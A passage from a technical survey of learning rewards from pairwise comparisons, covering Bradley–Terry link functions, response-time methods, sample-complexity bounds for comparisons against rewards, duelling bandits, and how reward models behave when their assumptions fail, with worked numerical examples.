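Under these conditions, there is a utility function r for which P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D) exactly when r(A) − r(B) ≥ r(C) − r(D). Any two such functions differ only by a positive affine transformation.

The quadruple condition involves four options. If r(A) − r(B) is at least r(C) − r(D), then rearranging shows that r(A) − r(C) is at least r(B) − r(D). Experimenters can check this against data. Davidson and Marschak tested an implication that needs only three options. If a judge tends to choose A over B and B over C, the judge should choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B or B over C.

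The condition about D guarantees an option at every utility level between the worst and the best, so an experimenter can build a utility scale. The experimenter assigns the worst option a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, then looks for an option M for which P(best, M) = P(M, worst). Equal frequencies mean equal differences in utility, so M has a utility of 0.5 whatever the link function F is. Finding further midpoints in the same way adds marks to the scale at 0.25 and 0.75, then at the eighths, and so on. Any other option falls between two neighbouring marks, and the experimenter can find which two by checking which marks it beats more than half the time. The experimenter can then recover F by comparing choice frequencies with the utility differences on this scale.

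Davidson and Marschak thought sums of money were close enough to continuous for this purpose. There are also many possible responses to a prompt, but a developer can't produce on demand one that wins exactly as often as it loses. Confirming that two frequencies are equal would also take many repeated judgements of the same pair. The proof also assumes that no choice in the set is unanimous. Statisticians still pursue the idea. For example, Fang and colleagues mention a 2026 model by Song and colleagues that leaves the link function unspecified.

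### Three outcomes and two link functions

With only a few options, there is no scale for measuring preference strength, and if the link function is unknown, the best action may be impossible to identify. Wang and colleagues prove this in Lemma 2 using three outcomes. Judges choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80%, and A over C 90.3%.

If B's utility is zero, a logistic link with β = 1 gives A a utility of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 and C a utility of −ln(0.8/0.2) = −1.386. The gap between A and C is 2.233, and σ(2.233) = 0.903, which matches the data.

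A link function made of two straight lines fits the same data with utilities of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. For positive gaps z up to 0.3, F(z) = 0.5 + z, and for larger gaps, F(z) = 0.8 + 0.516(z − 0.3). The gaps between the utilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which give F(0.2) = 0.7, F(0.3) = 0.8 and F(0.5) = 0.903.

An agent has to choose between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.61 and C with probability 0.39.

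| | Logistic link | Two-line link |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities of A, B and C | 0.847, 0, −1.386 | 0.2, 0, −0.3 |
| Value of the lottery | 0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386 = −0.024 | 0.61 × 0.2 − 0.39 × 0.3 = +0.005 |
| Better action | B for certain | The lottery |

The paper's appendix swaps the two weights. With a weight of 0.39 on A, the lottery would be worth −0.515 on the logistic scale and −0.105 on the other, so B would be better on both scales and the example would not prove the lemma. With the weights in the table, the lemma holds.

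The mistake would reduce the agent's utility by only about 1% of the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. The agent should take the lottery if the chance of A exceeds 0.621 on the logistic scale or 0.6 on the two-line scale, so the two scales disagree when the chance is 0.61. A normal link would put the threshold at 0.616, though it would also predict that A is chosen over C 91.4% of the time instead of 90.3%.

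If the link can be any increasing function, the frequencies constrain B's utility much less. Rescale the utilities so that C is 0 and A is 1. Judges prefer B to C more often than they prefer A to B, so the gap between B and C must be the wider one, which puts B between 0.5 and 1. Values of 0.55 and 0.95 both fit all three frequencies under some increasing link. A lottery with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C has an expected utility of 0.75, so it is better than B at the first value and worse at the second. In either case, choosing wrongly between B and the lottery would lose 0.2, a fifth of the range.

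Debreu's ruler would resolve the original example with six more options. On the rescaled utilities, B is at 0.621 under the logistic link and at 0.6 under the two-line link. The six options are placed at successive midpoints of 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625, 0.594 and 0.609, and the last lies between the two values for B. If judges choose B over that option more than half the time, B is above 0.609, which rules out the two-line scale.

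### Spelling errors and dangerous advice

Even when the link function is known, the frequency of a choice may not measure how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Judges would choose the improved response nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the improvements as about equally important.

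Davidson and Marschak described this problem in 1958. People always prefer six cents to five and always prefer $5,000 to nothing. If equal choice frequencies meant equal differences in utility, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000, a conclusion they called "intuitively absurd". They suggested excluding pairs where people always choose the same option, but had not worked out what other conditions the theory would then need.

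A defender of the model can reply that "nearly every time" can cover very different frequencies. Suppose judges pick the misspelt response once in 100 comparisons and the dangerous one once in 10,000. The log-odds are then 4.6 and 9.2, so the model assigns the medical correction twice the utility gap of the spelling correction. If mistakes become rarer in a consistent way as the stakes rise, their frequency can be used to measure the strength of the preference.

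Estimating a large utility gap from choices takes many comparisons. With n comparisons of one pair and β = 1, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1 / √(n p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the better response. A standard error of 0.2 requires about 130 comparisons if the gap is 1, about 3,800 if it is 5, and about 550,000 if it is 10. More generally, *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that when rewards are linear in the features of a response, the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward.

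The estimated strength of a preference also depends on the shape of the link function at large gaps, where data are scarcest. With a normal link instead of a logistic one, the medical gap would be 1.6 times the spelling gap rather than twice. Careless mistakes make large gaps even harder to tell apart. Suppose judges answer at random 10% of the time, as "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes. Under a logistic link, they then choose the better option 94.4% of the time when the gap is 5 and 95% of the time when it is 50. To distinguish these gaps, a developer would have to know the rate of random answers to within a fraction of a percentage point.

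More seriously, a judge's mistakes may depend on how easy a flaw is to spot. If 30% of judges miss a dangerous error in a dose, the log-odds in favor of correcting it are only 0.85, against 4.6 for the misspelling. The frequencies would be consistent, but they would wrongly rank correcting the misspelling as more important than correcting the dose.

Gambles can be used to check whether choice frequencies give the utility scale an agent needs for decisions under risk. A fair coin toss between A and B should have a utility halfway between theirs, so Davidson and Marschak require that judges choose A over the toss as often as they choose the toss over B. If choice frequencies fail this test, they produce the wrong scale for such decisions. Gambles can also measure the stakes, as they do when judges never err. If a judge would accept a misspelt answer for certain rather than a gamble with a 99%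 chance of a perfect answer and a 1% chance of dangerous advice, then the misspelling matters less than a hundredth as much to that judge as the dangerous advice.

Whitfill and Slocum tested the model using their dataset of more than 25,000 judgements of what people would pay for a better response. They trained one reward model on these prices and another on the choices alone, then compared the reward gaps each implied with held-out prices. The model trained on prices had a 56% lower mean squared error. Some advantage was likely, because it was trained in the same units as the test, while the unit of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary.

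The prices were also more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. This is weaker evidence against the model, because the logistic curve describes repeated judgements of one pair, whereas the prices came from many pairs with different gaps.

### When the noise differs between prompts

The Bradley–Terry model can also fail because β changes from prompt to prompt. Judges may be surer of themselves about wording than about history, for example. If β(x) is the value for prompt x, then

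P(y chosen over y′) = σ(β(x)[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]).

Replacing r(x, y) with r′(x, y) = β(x) · r(x, y) and setting β to 1 on every prompt gives the same probabilities. The data therefore identify only the product β(x) · r(x, y), up to an offset for each prompt.

Suppose correcting a fact on one prompt is worth 2 and improving the wording on another is worth 1. If β is 1 for the factual prompt and 2 for the wording prompt, then β times the worth of the improvement is 2 for both. Judges choose the better response 88% of the time in each case, so a developer can't tell from the data that the correction should come first.

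The inferred rewards still rank the responses to each prompt correctly, so the error would do no harm if the policy could always give the best response. But the KL penalty makes the policy trade higher reward against staying close to the reference policy, so the size of the reward gap matters too. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and λ is 1. The best policy gives the better response a probability of σ(gap), which is 0.88 for the factual prompt and 0.73 for the wording prompt. A policy trained on the inferred rewards gives it 0.88 on both, so on the wording prompt it moves further from the reference policy than the small improvement justifies.

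Assumptions about noise have changed conclusions in economics. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study by Buschena and Zilberman (2000) that compared expected utility with alternative theories of choice. The alternatives fitted the data better when the researchers assumed equal noise for every pair of options, but not when they let the noise vary across pairs.

If the noise is symmetric around the true gap, an option that wins more than half the time still has the higher utility, even if the amount of noise varies. Lopsided noise can reverse the order. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a choice between a safe dollar and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. The person values m dollars at m^α, where α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. The gamble is better only when α exceeds 1, so the person takes it 40% of the time. Yet its average utility is higher by about 0.05, because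 the person likes it very much on some occasions and never dislikes it by as much. (The comparison assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person on every occasion.)

A developer who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the safe dollar had the higher average utility. The paper proves that without any restriction on the noise, one cannot infer a preference between any two options from choice frequencies.

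### Strength from a single comparison

All these arguments depend on knowing the frequencies, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair. The observed frequency is then either 0% or 100%. If the reward model could score each pair in isolation, the loss −log σ(gap) would keep falling as the gap grew, so the best-fitting gap would be infinite.

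In practice the network generalises between similar pairs, which keeps the scores finite. Kaufmann and colleagues note that standard RLHF can learn how strong preferences are only through this generalisation. Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs in which one answer cites a source and the other doesn't, and judges choose the answer with the source in 88 of them. If the pairs look alike to the network in other respects, it will learn to score an answer about 2 points higher for citing a source.

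This works if the true gaps within the group are similar. Suppose instead that the source makes no difference in half the pairs and a difference of 4 in the rest. Judges choose the cited answer 50% of the time in the first half and 98% of the time in the second, or 74% overall. A network that can't tell the two kinds of pair apart will learn a gap of about 1.05, although the average gap is 2. The apparent strength of a preference therefore depends on both the link function and which pairs the network treats as similar.

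### What response times add

People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so the time a judge takes can supply some of the information that the choice leaves out. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that even experiments designed for other purposes often record time stamps, which researchers can use to recover response times.

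The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, explains choices and times together. A judge accumulates evidence about A and B. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap, d, while random noise pushes it up and down. The judge chooses A when the total reaches a barrier at +a, or B when it reaches −a. A cautious judge has a high barrier. Sawarni and colleagues give the resulting formulas:

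P(A chosen) = σ(2ad), and mean decision time = (a/d) tanh(ad),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a. On their own they reveal only the product of caution and gap, but the times provide a second equation.

In the earlier example, judges chose the correction worth 2 on one prompt and the wording improvement worth 1 on the other equally often, 88% of the time. With β equal to 1 for the correction and 2 for the wording, the barriers are 0.5 and 1, and the mean decision times are 0.19 and 0.76 in the model's units. Judges take four times as long over the wording, and a developer can work out from this that the utility gap there is half as large.

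The calculation assumes that the evidence is equally noisy on both prompts. If the noise varies as well as the barrier, the developer has two equations and three unknowns.

Response times help most when choices are nearly unanimous, because the choice frequency barely changes once the utility gap is wide, while the mean decision time continues to fall in inverse proportion to the gap. Estimating a gap of 10 on the log-odds scale with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 550,000 comparisons from choices alone. Sawarni and colleagues' formulas imply that about 500 would be enough with response times and a known barrier.

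Their training method must work from one observation of each pair. With a = 1, the reward gap equals the average choice (coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average time, so a network could learn the gap given the average time for every pair. Errors in the estimated times would distort the rewards, so the method adds a correction to the loss that cancels the effect of small errors. In synthetic and partly synthetic experiments, including one on images, it learned rewards better than training on choices alone.

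Alós-Ferrer and colleagues do not need the full drift-diffusion model. They assume only that a decision is faster when the judge's momentary preference is stronger. If judges have chosen A at least as often as B by every deadline, then A's average utility is at least as high as B's, whatever the shape of the noise. In the example of the safe dollar, the quickest decisions are all for the gamble, because only the gamble is ever very strongly preferred. The safe dollar takes the lead only later. Neither option is ahead at every deadline, so the test is inconclusive, whereas assuming symmetric noise would have led to the wrong conclusion.

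If the noise is symmetric and has the same shape for every pair, response times can also predict choices that nobody has observed. Suppose judges have compared A with C and B with C, but never A with B. In half of all trials between B and C, the momentary preference for B exceeds the true gap between the two options. These are the fastest choices of B, so the experimenter finds the time within which judges chose B in half of all trials between B and C. The share of trials between A and C in which judges chose A within that time is the predicted probability of choosing A over B. The method doesn't require a formula for the link function.

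Response times can also show that no utility scale fits. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used them to separate noise from preference in two datasets and found that a substantial proportion of intransitive choices reflected intransitive preferences.

Using response times on language model data is harder, because the recorded time includes reading. Sawarni and colleagues treat reading time as a constant in their main analysis but note that it may depend on the text. A judge might spot a misspelling in a second but need several minutes to check a dose, and the longer time would make the preference for the correct dose look weak. Like choice frequencies, response times measure how easily a judge can tell two options apart. For example, people choose six cents over five quickly and consistently, even though the difference in value is small.

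Kaufmann and colleagues reduce some of these problems with ResponseRank, a method that uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons. A group might contain only one judge's comparisons, so that a slow judge's times are never compared with a fast judge's. The method trains the reward model to give wider reward gaps to the faster comparisons in each group. When a group has a single comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

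In tests with simulated judges whose speeds differed, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to match its performance. A control with shuffled response times confirmed that this advantage depended on the times being informative. The language model experiments used agreement between annotators, instead of response times, as the signal of preference strength.

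## If the Bradley–Terry model holds, what do comparisons cost compared with rewards?

If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and developers know β, enough comparisons will reveal every difference in reward that an agent needs. Wang and colleagues count the episodes an agent runs separately from the comparisons people make. They prove that an agent can learn from comparisons in as many episodes as it would need with rewards. But the number of comparisons depends heavily on how large the differences in reward are.

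### Turning comparisons into reward labels

Their method, the preference-to-reward interface, sits between the judges and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm runs as usual, and the interface supplies the reward for each trajectory τ as follows.

1. Before training, a random policy produces one reference trajectory, τ₀, which never changes. The interface starts with a set of plausible reward functions.
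2. If all the plausible functions agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀) to within 2ε₀, where ε₀ is a chosen tolerance, the interface returns that difference and nobody has to judge anything.
3. If they disagree, people compare τ with τ₀ m times. The interface takes the share of votes for τ and inverts the link function F to get an estimated difference, r̂.
4. The interface returns r̂ and discards every reward function whose squared errors on the labels so far add up to more than ε₀²/4.

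Suppose the parcel robot's reference trajectory is a delivery by a stuck lift, which returns 0, and β is 0.5. Judges prefer a delivery by the stairs 95.3% of the time, so r̂ = ln(0.953/0.047)/0.5, or about 6. If the reference had been the stairs, every label would be 6 lower, which would not affect any choice between policies. Suppose also that every plausible reward function gives 10 points for delivery and deducts a fixed amount per minute. The label for the stairs then nearly determines that amount, and the interface can label other deliveries without further comparisons.

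Two more obvious approaches have drawbacks. If developers asked people about every trajectory, the human workload would grow with the length of training, and training would have to pause for each answer. If they learned the whole reward function first without a good existing dataset, they would have to explore the environment to find trajectories worth judging, which is at least as hard as the original problem.

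### The guarantee

Theorem 4 makes three assumptions:

- The true reward function is in the set the interface starts with.
- The developers know F, and its slope is at least α > 0 at every gap that can occur. (If they don't know F, the best policy can be impossible to identify.)
- The learning algorithm tolerates small errors. It still finds a policy within ε of the best expected return if every reward label is wrong by up to g(ε).

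The agent then finds such a policy, with high probability, in the same number of episodes as the algorithm needs with true rewards. The number of comparisons is at most about

d² / (α² g(ε)²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is the eluder dimension of the reward functions, which measures how many times a learner can be badly surprised before it has pinned down the right one. For rewards that are linear in a list of features, d is roughly the number of features.

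One factor of d is the maximum number of trajectories that people have to judge, because the interface requests votes only when some plausible reward function is wrong about τ by more than ε₀, which can happen at most d times. The rest of the formula is m, the number of votes per trajectory. An average of m votes typically misses the true probability by about 1/√m, and dividing by the slope gives a reward error of about 1/(α√m). Up to d of these errors add up in step 4, so each must be smaller than ε₀/√d, or the interface might discard the true reward. So m must be about d/(α²ε₀²), where ε₀ is half of g(ε).

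For a task with N state–action pairs and episodes of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the bounds are

- H³N/ε² episodes, and
- H²N²/(α²ε²) comparisons of single steps.

In this case d is about N and g(ε) is about ε/H, which gives the second line. Halving ε quadruples both the episodes and the comparisons. Doubling N doubles the episodes but quadruples the comparisons, so in a large environment the comparisons people make can outnumber the episodes the agent runs. The phrase "small or no extra costs" in the paper's abstract is best read as referring to episodes.

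The m votes on a pair also have to be independent. One person who sees the same two clips 500 times will remember their earlier answer, so the votes would have to come from many people with the same utilities. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rankings. A judge who ranks K trajectories could in theory replace about K/2 separate comparisons, but only if the judge ranked several copies of the same two trajectories independently.

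They also give a more specialised algorithm, P-OMLE, that makes one comparison with the reference per round and refits the reward by maximum likelihood. When whole trajectories are compared, it reduces the dependence on d from cubic to linear, but the factor 1/α² remains.

### Why large gaps are expensive

The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. With β = 1:

| Gap in reward | How often the worse option wins | Slope of the curve |
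|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 0.0066 |
| 8 | 1 in 2,980 | 0.00034 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.000045 |

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a gap is 8 or 10. After 1,000 comparisons, the votes will probably be unanimous either way. After 10,000, there will be about three reversals on average if the gap is 8 and usually none if it is 10. A guess based on that count will be right roughly 85% to 92% of the time. Ten comparisons are enough to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 2 about as reliably.

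Scores don't have this problem. If judges reported their noisy impression of each option, instead of only which impression was better, five scores for each option would distinguish 8 from 10 about 89% of the time, and 0 from 2 equally often, because the error in an average score doesn't depend on the gap. (This assumes a scale with no ceiling. On a five-star scale, two excellent answers may both get five stars.)

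In Theorem 4, α is the slope at the largest possible gap. If judges compare single steps, the gap is at most 1, the slope is at least 0.197 and 1/α² is about 26. If they compare whole trajectories of ten steps, the gap can reach 10 and 1/α² is about 490 million. That figure is pessimistic because the proof does not use the fact that nearly unanimous votes vary little from sample to sample. For a single pair, the number of votes needed grows only like 1/α, which is still exponential in the gap. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their conclusion and conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace the worst case.

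### Choosing what to compare

The fixed reference trajectory, τ₀, is part of the reason so many comparisons are needed. A random policy usually produces a poor trajectory, so once the agent is competent, all its trajectories beat τ₀ and the votes no longer distinguish good ones from excellent ones. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize language model methods on these grounds when they always draw the second response from the reference policy or another weak one. Earlier bounds for online RLHF, in which people judge new responses during training, all grew exponentially with the range of rewards, and some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable.

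Chen and colleagues prove that the exponential factor can be avoided. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, trains in stages and draws the second response from the previous stage's policy, so the opponent improves along with the agent. Suppose the reward of the agent's response is at most 1 higher than that of its opponent's, so that it wins at most 73% of the time. A far better response would beat the same opponent nearly every time, and a difference in win rate that large is easy to detect. The number of samples then grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the exponential factor in the same way, by optimising win rates instead of rewards.

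This solves the problem of finding a good response. A developer who needs the size of a large gap, for instance to evaluate a gamble, can measure it in smaller pieces. If four intermediate options divide a gap of 10 into five gaps of 2, comparing each neighbouring pair about 1,200 times gives the total a standard error of 0.2. That takes about 6,000 comparisons, instead of 550,000 for measuring the gap directly. The reduction depends on finding suitable intermediate options and on the model's assumption that gaps add up exactly.

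### Margin and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties that determine how much data a reward model needs. The margin is the true gap in reward between two responses. Connectivity, κ, measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter at test time. It is the lowest value, over all pairs of reward models in the class, of their mean squared disagreement about the gaps in the training pairs divided by their mean squared disagreement about the test responses. If κ is close to zero, two models can agree on almost all the training data and still score the test responses very differently.

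When the Bradley–Terry model holds and the class contains the true reward, the mean squared error of the estimated gaps is at most proportional to

(1/κ) · (1/c) · (complexity of the class + M/√n),

where n is the number of comparisons and M depends on the range of scores and the required confidence. The constant c is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible gap, so saturation raises the cost here too. For a plain list of items, κ is zero if the comparisons split into groups that nobody has compared with each other, like the poems and programs earlier.

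A second bound applies to accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model puts in the right order. For any threshold k, accuracy is at least the share of pairs with a score gap above k, minus a term proportional to 1/(k²κ). Pairs with large gaps are therefore easy to order, even though the gaps are hard to measure, because a moderate error won't reverse the order. In a synthetic test with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the order of the scores but spaced them evenly, which widened the smallest gaps. This made the reward model clearly more accurate when data were scarce, but the advantage shrank with more data.

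They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a set of general instruction-following comparisons.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

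SHP has the smallest margins but outperforms the two datasets that emphasise safety, which fits the theory. But the evidence is weak, with only four datasets. UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity.

### Bandits that learn from comparisons

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly from the same K options, each with an unknown average reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best one. If an option's average reward is Δ below the best, the agent needs about log(T)/Δ² tries over T rounds to rule it out, and each try loses Δ. Good algorithms such as UCB (upper confidence bound) therefore have regret of about log T times the sum of 1/Δ over all options worse than the best.

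In a duelling bandit, the agent picks two options and observes only which one wins. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) show in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* how to solve this problem with ordinary bandit algorithms. The agent's unobserved reward is the average utility of the two options. They assume that each option's utility r lies between 0 and 1 and that the link is linear, so A beats B with probability (1 + r(A) − r(B))/2.

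The Doubler algorithm divides time into periods, each twice as long as the last. Within a period, it draws the left option from a fixed distribution, and an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the right option and receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Because the left option's distribution is fixed, the right option's chance of winning increases linearly with its utility, so the bandit algorithm can treat wins as rewards. In the next period, Doubler draws the left option from the right options chosen in this one. With UCB as the bandit algorithm, regret grows as log² T instead of log T.

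A second algorithm, MultiSBM, removes the extra logarithm. It runs a separate copy of the bandit algorithm for each possible left option, and each round's right option becomes the next round's left. Over a long enough run, its regret matches UCB's up to a constant. A third, Sparring, runs two bandit algorithms against each other. Ailon and colleagues could not prove a bound for it, but it had the lowest regret in all their experiments.

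Comparisons can't do much better than rewards here either, because any duelling algorithm can solve an ordinary bandit problem with at most twice the regret. But a linear link never saturates, whereas the logistic link in the Bradley–Terry model flattens when utility gaps are large. The experiments did include a logistic link, but only with utilities between 0.2 and 0.8, where the curve is almost straight. They show that comparisons do nearly as well as rewards when gaps are small, but they don't test the large gaps where comparisons do worse.

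### Bandits with both signals

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, study an agent that receives both signals. In each round it picks one option to score and two to compare. A weight w sets how much the regret from scoring counts, and the regret from comparing counts 1 − w. Let Δ be the gap in average score between an option and the best one, and let D be the best option's chance of beating it, minus one half. If the best option is also the most informative opponent, any algorithm that reliably keeps regret low must incur at least a constant times

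log T × the sum, over the worse options, of the smaller of w/Δ and (1 − w)/D.

The agent can therefore use whichever signal costs less for each option. Suppose w is 0.5 and there are two worse options. The first scores 0.05 below the best option and loses to it 70% of the time, so ruling it out costs 10 with scores and 2.5 with comparisons. The second scores 0.4 below the best and loses to it 55% of the time, so ruling it out costs 1.25 with scores and 10 with comparisons. Using comparisons for the first and scores for the second costs 3.75 in total, against 11.25 for scores alone and 12.5 for comparisons alone.

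The agent doesn't know these gaps in advance. A simple algorithm, ElimFusion, keeps one list of candidates and removes an option as soon as either signal shows it is worse, but it uses comparisons inefficiently when there are many options. DecoFusion randomly picks one signal in each round for exploring and uses the other on the option that currently looks best. Its regret matches the lower bound up to a constant, and in one simulation it was about 41 times lower than ElimFusion's. If using one signal adds no regret, DecoFusion does all its exploring with that signal, and its total regret stops growing with T.

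Neither algorithm converts comparisons into rewards. Wang, Zeng and colleagues assume only that the option with the higher average score wins more than half the time, so the agent doesn't need to know the link function. This assumption is enough to choose a single best option, because that choice depends only on the order.

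## What does a Bradley–Terry reward model learn when its assumptions fail?

A Bradley–Terry fit produces scores even when no scores could have generated the comparisons. The meaning of those scores depends on which pairs people compared, how close to unanimous their choices were, and what they had in mind when choosing.

### When scores can reproduce the comparisons

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead of the model. Each record in a preference dataset has a prompt, a winner and a loser. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The conditional preference distribution, ω, is the share of comparisons between y and y′ that y wins:

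ω(y over y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)].

If A beats B in 60 records and loses in 20, ω is 60/80 = 0.75. This definition requires no assumption about how the judges decided or whether they were people.

Scores can reproduce ω exactly if and only if every response has a positive weight h such that, for every pair in the data,

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

The score is then the logarithm of h. This condition is demanding because, as Fang and colleagues point out, n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise win rates but only n − 1 free scores. For 100 responses to one prompt, 99 free scores would have to account for 4,950 win rates.

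One way to guarantee the condition is to draw winners and losers independently. Suppose a developer takes every winner from a good model and every loser from a bad one. The good model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the bad model writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A beats C with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and loses to it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the odds are 36 to 1. Theorem 4.4 gives the score of each response as

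r(x, y) = ln [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)],

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of drawing y as a winner and as a loser. The scores here are 1.79, 0 and −1.79, and the gap of 3.58 between A and C matches the odds. The theorem also has a converse: if scores fit ω, some process with independent winners and losers would produce the same ω.

These scores measure how much more often the good model writes a response than the bad model does. If the good model also writes longer answers, the scores reward length even if people don't prefer it.

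Developers also make pairs by editing a bad response into a good one. The winner then depends heavily on the loser, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit. But dependence doesn't prove a poor fit. When Bradley–Terry judges compare two responses from the same model, scores fit the data perfectly, yet winners and losers are still dependent because a strong loser usually had a stronger opponent.

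### The choice of pairs changes the answer

When no scores fit, training finds the closest ones. Theorem 5.2 shows that, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the Bradley–Terry loss is

average over compared pairs of KL(ω ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

For each pair, the KL divergence compares two win–loss distributions, one with the true win rate and one with the model's predicted win rate. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so pairs that judges compare often have a large influence on the scores, and pairs they never compare have none.

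Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Fitting the first two results requires h(A)/h(B) = 9 and h(B)/h(C) = 9, so h(A)/h(C) = 81. The third requires h(A)/h(C) = 1/9, so no weights fit all three. The table shows the closest fit for different shares of A–C comparisons, with the rest split equally between A–B and B–C.

| Share of comparisons between A and C | Gap between A and B, and between B and C | Predicted chance that A beats C |
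|---|---|---|
| None | 2.197 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 0.98 | 88% |
| One third | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | −0.49 | 27% |

The true chance is 10% in every row. With equal sampling, the three scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair, although the judges have strong preferences about all of them. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but gives the wrong answer for A against C a probability close to 1. A developer who tested the model only on pairs in the dataset would not find this error.

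The last row reverses the ranking, putting C first and A last, even though the judges are the same in every row. The response the policy learns to favour therefore depends on how the data were collected, which a developer may have chosen for convenience or left to whichever responses the model happened to produce.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, without changing the best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were within about 0.07 of the best-fitting ones, but the predicted win rates still missed the true ones by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when the Bradley–Terry model held.

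It is less clear how common cycles are in practice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* looked for them in Chatbot Arena votes comparing language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cyclic patterns accounted for 4.2% of the squared variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty.

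So no single score per model explains the votes exactly, but the best scores lose only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Counting each tie as half a win also weakens the evidence against an exact fit, raising the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06. The votes pool many prompts and many people, so they provide little evidence about cycles among the answers to a single prompt, which are the cycles that matter for a reward model.

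### Near-certain choices override the KL penalty

A Bradley–Terry model can also have no finite best fit when the comparisons are too consistent. If a response wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so its best score is infinite. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 result that finite best-fit scores exist only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

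Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an infinite reward gap leaves the KL penalty with no effect on the trained policy. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the best policy under the penalty gives the winner odds of exp(gap/λ). When the gap is infinite, so are the odds, whatever the value of λ. The table shows how the winner's probability rises as judges approach unanimity under a strong penalty, λ = 5. The last column is for identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative that Azar and colleagues propose.

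| Judges who choose the winner | Probability under RLHF or DPO | Probability under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 52.0% |
| 99% | 71% | 52.4% |
| 99.99% | 86% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 52.5% |

True unanimity may be rare, but small samples often appear unanimous. If 80% of people prefer a response, three judges will all choose it 51% of the time. When each pair is judged only once, as is usual, every observed preference is unanimous.

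Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF partly avoids the problem by accident. Its reward model rarely fits the data perfectly, and developers regularise it, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, though stopping training early can help.

Their diagnosis starts from a general objective. The policy π produces a response y, a sampling distribution μ produces an opponent y′, and training maximises

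average of Ψ(P(y chosen over y′)) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀),

where Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to taking the log-odds, Ψ(q) = ln[q/(1 − q)]. An increase in win rate from 50% to 73% then counts for as much as one from 99% to 99.6%. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, so the reward for a response is its average win rate. That can't exceed 1, and the penalty always has something finite to work against.

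Like DPO, IPO trains directly on comparisons. Its loss is

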